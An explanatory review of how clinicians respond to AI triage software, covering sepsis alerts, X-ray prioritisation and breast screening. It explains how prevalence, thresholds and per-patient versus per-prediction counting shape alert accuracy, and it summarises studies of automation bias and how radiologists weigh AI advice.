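# How clinicians respond to AI triage, and how local conditions shape that response

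## What triage algorithms do and who answers them

*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) defines triage as the systematic assessment of urgency and risk to determine the level, timing and pathway of care. A triage algorithm is software that does part of this assessment. It computes a score for each patient or image, and when the score reaches a set threshold, staff see a flag, which may be an alert on a screen, a label, or a higher place in a queue. Such software is already common. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

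Triage software flags patients but does not treat them, so their care depends on who sees the flag and what that person is free to do. Both vary a good deal between the main uses.

### Four pipelines

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival. The Epic model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each emergency and hospital patient. CHARTwatch, a system for general medical wards in a Canadian hospital, looks more broadly for patients who are getting worse. It runs every hour. According to *From compute to care*, its high-risk alerts go to a phone carried by the doctors' team and to the phone of the charge nurse, who runs the shift. These clinicians can examine the patient, order tests, start treatment or watch more closely. At two emergency departments in San Diego, a sepsis model called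 COMPOSER alerts the patient's nurse instead. The nurse can reply that they will notify the doctor immediately, that treatment is already in progress, or that they don't suspect an infection. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues chose nurses because nurses open patients' charts often, while a doctor with 15 to 20 patients may not have the right chart open when the alert appears (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024).

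In emergency departments, a nurse assigns each arriving patient an urgency level, commonly from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software at three American departments that suggests this level. The software uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees a suggested level with reasons in ordinary language, and may assign a different one. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go to the front of the queue, those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track for minor problems, and those at level 3 tend to wait longest. Under-triage means giving an urgent patient too low a priority, and over-triage means giving a patient more urgent care than the condition warrants.

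X-rays wait in a worklist until a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer reports on them. Prioritisation software examines each image as it arrives and flags suspicious ones for earlier reading. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested this in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. The radiologist or radiographer can report a flagged image sooner, but may have no power to free up a scanner slot for the CT scan that should follow a worrying X-ray.

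Breast screening in the United Kingdom uses double reading, in which two trained readers examine every mammogram and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Arbitration, a further human review, settles disagreements, and at some centres it also covers every proposed recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past images from 50,000 women to study what happens if software replaces the second reader. The software's result then counts as one of the two readings, and arbitrators are the people who respond to it. At a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, a case gets no further review if the first reader and the software agree.

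### The measures, on 1,000 patients

One of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied was Oregon Health & Science University, where 6.4% of the hospital visits they analysed led to sepsis. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases, which in Oregon meant a score of 29. Scaled to 1,000 patients, their results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
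|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 112 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 824 | 850 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The 38 are true flags, the 112 are false flags and the 26 are misses. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 64 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, here 38 of 64, or about 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the software does not flag, here 824 of 936, or 88%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true, here 38 of 150, or about one in four. PPV comes closest to what a nurse experiences on receiving an alert, and it falls as the condition gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have sepsis, here 824 of 850, or 97%.

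These figures count each patient once, as flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis reached the threshold. But the median patient in Oregon received 83 scores. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately and asked whether sepsis began within the next four hours, PPV at the same hospital dropped to 2%. Staff would have had to evaluate about 60 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can reduce this workload by silencing repeat alerts for some hours. Still, a published PPV is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts patients or scores.

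The AUC, the figure that developers quote most readily, measures how well a model ranks patients. The Oregon model's AUC of 0.85 means that it gave the higher score to the patient who developed sepsis in 85% of random pairs of one patient who did and one who did not. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not determine how many flags staff receive at the threshold in use. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review, cites another sepsis model with the same AUC, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64%. Among the 1,000 patients above, that model would produce 58 true flags and 337 false ones, a total of 395, compared with 150 at the Oregon threshold. A third model in the review has a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, which would mean only 19 false flags but 47 missed cases. The developers tested these models on different patients, so these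 figures can't be used to rank them, but they do show how much the burden on staff can vary at the same AUC.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) make the same distinction in their review of emergency triage. They pooled four studies of adults and found an AUC of 0.874, but cautioned that such a figure does not establish that decisions at a working threshold or patient outcomes improve.

### Too much trust and too little

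Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a wrong output when one's own judgement would have been right. Under-reliance means disregarding a correct output. Each cell of the table allows one of these errors. A doctor who starts antibiotics because of one of the 112 false flags, despite signs that would otherwise have ruled out infection, has relied too much on the software. A nurse who would have noticed one of the 26 missed patients but was reassured by the absence of a flag has made the same error. Dismissing one of the 38 true flags is under-reliance. Anxiously rechecking the 824 patients the software correctly left unflagged is also under-reliance, though it wastes time rather than endangering lives. Because one flag in four is true, taking a second look at a flagged patient is sensible and counts as neither error, even when the flag is false.

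Hospitals and vendors often offer "a human in the loop" as the safeguard against software errors. This establishes who makes the final decision but not which way that person will err, and the evidence suggests that good intentions are a poor guide to that. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier studies had found that on average it helped or made no difference. The 2009 analysis found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others, and that it could worsen the decisions of readers who said they mistrusted it.

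Alberdi and colleagues think complacency, the usual explanation, is too simple. A reader may miss a cancer because checking the software's false marks has used up the time for searching the rest of the image. A reader who knows the software will check the image afterwards may also let a borderline feature pass that would otherwise have led to a recall. Telling staff to be vigilant does little to prevent either problem.

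How much people say they trust software does not predict well whether they will rely on it too little or too much. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which some people who reported high trust still switched to manual control, and others who reported low trust still followed poor automation, particularly under heavy workload. Both errors can save time. A hurried nurse might dismiss alerts because each takes minutes to check, and in the same hour skip a round of other patients because the software has not flagged them.

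Research on warnings in aviation and industry separated these two habits long before hospitals had much triage software. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students judge a simulated production process with the help of a warning light, and found that they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The results suggested two dimensions of trust, which Meyer (2004) developed into a general account in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is holding back while it is silent. (Reliance here is narrower than in "over-reliance", which covers mistakes of both kinds.) In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance.

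False alarms can also weaken people's trust in an alarm's silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 undergraduates a tracking task and a gauge to monitor. One group's alarm gave many false alerts but never missed a failure. The experimenters told participants which kind of error to expect, so this group could safely ignore the gauge while the alarm was silent. Yet their tracking suffered even then, a sign that they were still checking the gauge. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, likewise found that false alarms weakened trust in silence, but that misses did not change how people responded to alarms.

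These effects were found in students watching a gauge, so their size may not carry over to nurses on a ward. If the pattern does carry over, the 112 false flags would take staff time to answer and would also lead staff to recheck the 850 unflagged patients. Rechecking would be wasted effort for 824 of those patients but could help the 26 the algorithm missed.

### Local conditions and the question of benefit

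The same software operates under different conditions at each site. Sites differ in case mix, meaning which patients come and how ill they are. In Wong and colleagues' study, the sepsis rate ranged from 1.8% to 6.4% across four health systems. Workload includes both patients and flags per member of staff. COMPOSER produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, which demands far less of staff than an alarm that sounds several times a shift. Staffing determines whether anyone is available to respond, and Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the United Kingdom. The time in the shift also affects how tired people are and which senior colleagues are in the building.

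A nurse who believes an alert may still lack the authority to act on it, for example when a doctor has to prescribe the antibiotics. Equipment and follow-up services limit what even a convinced doctor can do. England's lung cancer pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of an abnormal chest X-ray, but Woznitza and colleagues report a median wait of 15 days for chest CT in April 2025.

A correct flag can lead to a better outcome only if it gives staff new information, and some of the 38 true flags would not. Wong and colleagues compared the time of each true flag with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In Oregon the flag came a median of 3.4 hours earlier, but for about a quarter of true flags the lead time was close to zero. Someone must also see the flag, believe it, and have the authority and means to act while acting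 still helps.

Few studies follow an alert through to the patient's outcome. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care, three of which measured clinical outcomes in actual use. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises a multi-site study of a sepsis alert called TREWS. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This result is encouraging, but clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so some of the gap may come from differences between the patients.

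Results also differ between sites that use the same software. After COMPOSER went live in San Diego, deaths from sepsis fell significantly at the safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients, but did not change significantly at the specialist referral hospital. Boussina and colleagues compared periods before and after the launch, without randomisation, so they cannot rule out other causes. In LungIMPACT, which was randomised, the median time to an X-ray report was 34 hours on days with prioritisation and 47 hours on days without it, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups.

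## How local patients and thresholds decide who is flagged

Two hospitals can run the same sepsis software at the same threshold, and their nurses can still get very different alerts. If sepsis is rare at a hospital, most alerts there are false even if the software is good. The software also tends to flag more people who don't have sepsis at hospitals where many patients are old or chronically ill.

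### Prevalence and the meaning of a flag

Bayes' rule shows how PPV depends on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The first product is the share of all patients who have the condition and are flagged. The second is the share who are flagged but don't have the condition.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The second version of Epic's sepsis model was running there, but clinicians did not see its scores. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, and 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 such stays, 33 involve sepsis, and the model flags about 20 of them. It also flags 12.4% of the other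 967, or about 120. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore about 14.5%, with about six false alerts for every true one.

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same and only prevalence changes, the formula gives:

| Prevalence | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | PPV | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 123 | about 5% | 20 |
| 3.3% | 20 | 120 | about 14.5% | 6 |
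| 10% | 62 | 112 | about 36% | just under 2 |

The total number of flags rises only from 129 to 174 per 1,000, while the share that are true rises sevenfold. The share rises because the patients start with higher odds of sepsis. A flag from this model is equally strong evidence in both places, multiplying the odds by five (62% divided by 12.4%). At 1% prevalence the odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, and at 10% they go from 1:9 to 5:9.

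In real hospitals, though, sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients. Among the Boston patients younger than 34, only 0.7% of stays involved sepsis, so multiplying the odds by five would give a PPV of about 3%, but the actual PPV was 22.9%. Among patients over 69, 7% of stays involved sepsis, and the same calculation gives 27%, but the actual PPV was 13.7%. Specificity was 99.2% in the younger group and 67.8% in the older one, probably because older people often have abnormal readings for reasons other than sepsis. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so its PPV is uncertain, but the older group's figures are firmer. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of all stays and about 60% of flagged stays, as calculated from the published rates. A hospital in a retirement town should therefore expect more alerts from this model than one next to a university, and those alerts may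 well be less reliable.

### One model in four health systems

Wong and colleagues studied the second Epic model across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits between August 2023 and March 2025. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic referral hospital. Emory, in Atlanta, contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed one safety-net hospital. All four had tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. The flags per 1,000 visits in this table are calculated from the other rows.

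| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged visits per 1,000 | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Median lead time before sepsis onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

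To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff in Michigan would have to deal with nearly four times as many flagged patients as staff at MetroHealth, and a smaller share of those flags would be true (a lower PPV). Sepsis is more than twice as common in Michigan, which would raise its PPV if specificity were equal, but Michigan's specificity is low enough to outweigh this.

The thresholds differ just as much. Michigan meets the 60% target at a score of 14, and Emory meets it at 37. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would flag many more patients if it used Michigan's. The study used the 60% target only to compare hospitals, and a hospital choosing its own threshold also has to consider how many alerts its staff can handle.

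Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than infections they develop in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, 72% and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Michigan and Oregon are also referral hospitals, whose patients are more complicated and stay longer. The median patient received 93 scores in Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so a Michigan patient without sepsis had many more chances to cross the threshold.

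The same software would also work better in a hospital that drew and processed blood faster. The model's scores in the first hour are unreliable until a complete blood count is available, so Epic advises discarding them. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within that hour and before a blood count was ready, compared with 10% at Emory. The researchers excluded these patients, but counting them as misses lowers sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

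The model's first version showed a similar pattern. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals, which found that this version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But sepsis also tends to be rarer at those hospitals, which lowers PPV.

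Departments within a single hospital also differ in this way. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk and many patients have abnormal readings. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but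 only 37.7% did in its intensive care unit. Smaller numbers of patients may explain part of that gap, since they make significance harder to reach. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine of the hospital's services.

Moving a model abroad can be harder still. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) applied a model trained on American intensive care patients to records from eight units in Berlin. At 80% sensitivity, the model raised 0.25 false alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis in the American data and 0.55 in Berlin. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours cut these rates to 0.06 and 0.14, which would still mean about 14 and 34 false alarms a day in a unit with ten patients without sepsis. The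 Berlin records lacked culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from long courses of antibiotics, which may account for some of the difference.

### When the patients change and the software does not

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in many hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the Epic model before and after COVID-19 reached four health systems. They used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

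Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. But alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, because the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, alerts reached 1,504 a day. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, so those who remained were sicker on average. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

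The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The study did not measure how many of the extra alerts were correct. Some may well have been, since many of the remaining patients were in danger. But hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong steps for a patient with COVID-19.

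### Alerts that follow the clinician's suspicion

A sepsis alert that arrives after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics adds no new information, but the doctor still has to read and dismiss it. The first version of Epic's model, released in 2018, often produced such alerts, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, well below the developer's own figure. At a threshold of 6, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, with a PPV of 12%. The disagreement with Epic was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition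 of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at timing directly. Using 77,582 stays in Michigan, they calculated the first version's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
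|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than tossing a coin. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score rose when a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, which likely explains the result. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, so the data could often have reflected their suspicion by then.

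This explains only part of the drop. Sepsis is hard to predict before anyone suspects it, with or without leaked information, and there is less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded scores after the first order.

The first version did poorly in busy emergency departments too. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Staff received alerts for 7,183 of these visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 7.6% of them. Half of the alerts in sepsis cases appeared after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alert appeared only when someone opened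 the patient's chart, which may have added to the delay. Another 3,180 patients had sepsis but never triggered an alert.

The second version is clearly better. At the four health systems in the 2026 validation, its AUC before the first sign of clinical suspicion was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and true flags came a median of 1.4 hours (Emory) to 7.1 hours (Michigan) ahead of the clinicians. These alerts were live, so clinicians may have placed some of their orders in response to them. Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the model silently. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, they found no loss of accuracy when they kept only scores from before the order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This may be the strictest of the three tests, because lactate was the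 most common first order in the Michigan data.

Lead time also depends on how the onset of sepsis is defined. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that most research uses. Emory's median warning of 1.9 hours would therefore often come about five hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics. The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because the clinicians surveyed had all the relevant facts on one page, while a doctor on a busy ward may not have opened the chart.

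### Counting patients or counting alerts

The 7,183 Houston alerts had a PPV of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours and 31.4% for sepsis at any point in the visit, including cases that had already begun. Changing the definition of sepsis can matter nearly as much. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores against three definitions. The model's AUC was highest, at 0.94, for the definition that American hospitals use in quality reporting, but only 1.2% of visits met that definition and the PPV was 6.8%. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89, but 2.9% of visits qualified and the PPV was 11.4%.

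The largest differences come from whether a study counts each patient once or counts every prediction. Tuttle and colleagues did both for the same Boston stays. In the per-patient analysis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. In the per-prediction analysis, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

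The per-patient method makes a model look better partly because it ignores any false alarm that a sepsis patient set off earlier in the stay. Results also look better when patients without sepsis leave quickly, because there is little time for a false alarm. In Boston, half of these patients had left within 4.7 hours, while patients with sepsis stayed a median of 6.8 days. Long observation has the opposite effect. In the Berlin data, many patients without sepsis had long records, and some reached a high peak score by chance. When Do and colleagues compared patients over similar lengths of time, the per-patient AUC rose by 0.08. A per-patient figure can therefore overstate or understate a model's performance, depending on how long a hospital keeps its patients.

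Other hospitals saw a smaller drop than Boston did. At the four health systems in the 2026 validation, the AUC fell from 0.82–0.92 per patient to 0.75–0.86 per prediction with a four-hour window, and at Mass General Brigham it fell from 0.89 to 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Unlike the Boston hospitals, those hospitals had adapted the model to their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Their average therefore leaves out any accuracy the model gains by scoring new arrivals higher than patients later in their stay, although 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours.

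The more useful count depends on the decision. A nurse drawing up a watchlist cares whether a patient will develop sepsis at some point in the stay, and staff at the four health systems would have needed to check between four and eight high scores to find one such case. The four-hour figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now. By that measure, staff would have needed to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one case.

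Silencing repeat alerts can suppress the alert that would have warned of sepsis, and it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the silence that followed could cover the hours just before sepsis began.

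## How clinicians interpret a score, a label or a heat map

Positive predictive value describes flagged patients on average, but a nurse or doctor who receives a flag is assessing one patient and usually has some suspicion already. How much the flag should change that suspicion depends on how strong it was and on whether the algorithm used information the clinician had not considered.

### How far a flag should move a suspicion

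For a single patient, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds express the clinician's suspicion before and after the flag. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the algorithm flags people with the condition, divided by the rate at which it flags people without it. For the Epic model in Boston it was 5, so a doctor who puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 10% should raise that estimate to about 36% after a flag. This is also the share of flagged patients who would have sepsis in a hospital where 10% of all patients have it. The absence of a flag is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.43 at the Boston figures, and would lower the same 10% suspicion to just under 5%.

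The 36% answer is right only if the flag is new evidence. Suppose the doctor arrived at 10% because the patient had a fever and a fast pulse, and the algorithm's score rose for the same reasons. Raising the suspicion to 36% would count those signs twice. Many patients with a fever and a fast pulse set off a flag whether or not they have sepsis, so the flag is worse at identifying sepsis among them than among patients in general. The doctor needs the likelihood ratio for patients who look like this one. To take invented figures, if the algorithm flags 80% of such patients who have sepsis and 40% of those who don't, the ratio is 2 and the suspicion should rise to 18%. If fever and pulse alone determine the flag, the ratio is 1 and the suspicion should stay at 10%.

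Clinicians rarely have the figures for this calculation, because published sensitivity and specificity usually describe all patients together. As a rough substitute, they can ask which of the algorithm's inputs they haven't seen yet. A flag that follows an unread blood result from ten minutes ago deserves more weight than one that follows a pulse the nurse has just taken.

### What radiologists did with the software's probabilities

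In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how closely radiologists come to this ideal. The paper first circulated in 2023, and the experiment used CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, so it is better evidence about people than about current software. The 227 radiologists read past chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients and gave a probability for each possible finding. They saw either the image alone or the image with the patient's history, CheXpert's probabilities, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five specialists in chest imaging.

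CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its output and the radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88. Before starting, the radiologists read about the software's accuracy and studied 50 example X-rays with its output. Seeing its probabilities during the experiment narrowed the gap between their estimates and the software's by 18% but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's history, which CheXpert did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

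The flat average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the software when it gave a probability close to zero, and worse when it gave a middling one. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule that allows people to give evidence the wrong weight:

log(posterior odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the software's output) + d × log(prior odds)

In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the software's output too little weight. The weight on the output (b) was 0.26 and the weight on their own initial suspicion (d) was 0.88, whereas both would be 1 for someone who weighs the evidence correctly. At those values, a radiologist with a 10% suspicion who saw an output with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the estimate to about 18% instead of 36%.

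Giving the software too little weight can't explain why radiologists sometimes did worse with it, because a person who always moves in the right direction, but not far enough, is still better off than without it. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treat the software's output as an independent opinion, although both opinions come largely from the same image. This can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition is present in 10% of patients, a radiologist sees a worrying shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the software gives 30%. If the software normally gives 80% when a shadow like this one is real disease, its 30% is a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the 30% as an independent opinion would raise it instead, because 30% is three times the usual risk.

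Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the software's output as independent would move radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the output increased their average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, they would move in the right direction without overshooting, and seeing the output reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, they would move in the right direction but might go too far, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel. The losses at middling probabilities are visible in the raw data. The explanation depends on a statistical model, though that model fit the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

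### Differences between readers

In the same experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the software, while the rest did not improve or became less accurate. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for traits that predict who benefits. They examined 140 of these radiologists on 15 findings. On a 100-point scale of error, the software's effect ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

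Yu and colleagues also found no consistent sign that weaker radiologists gain most from AI help. They measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. Measuring both on the same images would have made the worst readers seem to benefit most, because a radiologist who happens to misread an X-ray will probably do better on it the next time, with or without help.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and added a trait that the earlier analysis had left out, which was how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is on average 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, is well calibrated. Radiologists gained more from the software if they were better calibrated than others of similar accuracy, or less accurate than others who were similarly calibrated. The calibration result is plausible, because people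 who can tell when they are unsure have a better idea of when to take advice. But the differences were small, at 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait, compared with an average accuracy of about 90%. They were also not statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to approximate the one that Yu and colleagues used. These results are therefore a weak basis for a head of department to decide who should have the software.

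Readers also differ widely in ordinary hospital work. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they read more than 100,000 scans with software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They agreed with 84% of its flags on average, but some rejected half and others accepted nearly all. Radiologists on different shifts see different patients, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

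### When the advice is wrong

In Yu and colleagues' study, CheXpert's mistakes affected radiologists' accuracy more clearly than any personal trait did. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts', it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by about 17 points. So the radiologists, who gave good advice too little weight, also did not reliably recognise bad advice.

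In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

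| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't measure how much harm the advice did. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the radiologists never read the mammograms without the suggestions, so some of the 12 may have been hard anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. Experience helped here, although it predicted nothing in Yu and colleagues' study. The two findings are compatible if experience protects people from plainly wrong advice, which is rare, without increasing what they gain from ordinary advice.

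In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then assessed them again six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Half of the readers had at least 14 years of experience.

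Eye tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, readers fixated on slightly fewer points per second with the software (0.44) than without it (0.47). In the 2026 opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, attributes the lost detections to this difference. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer, noticed that the software hadn't marked it, and decided it was harmless.

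On 14 mammograms without cancer that the software had wrongly marked, readers recalled fewer women with the software than without it, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. In one such case, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a false finding without the software. Only two did so with it, although it displayed three marks. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers more than the mark alarmed them. But all the readers did the unaided round first, so practice may also have contributed.

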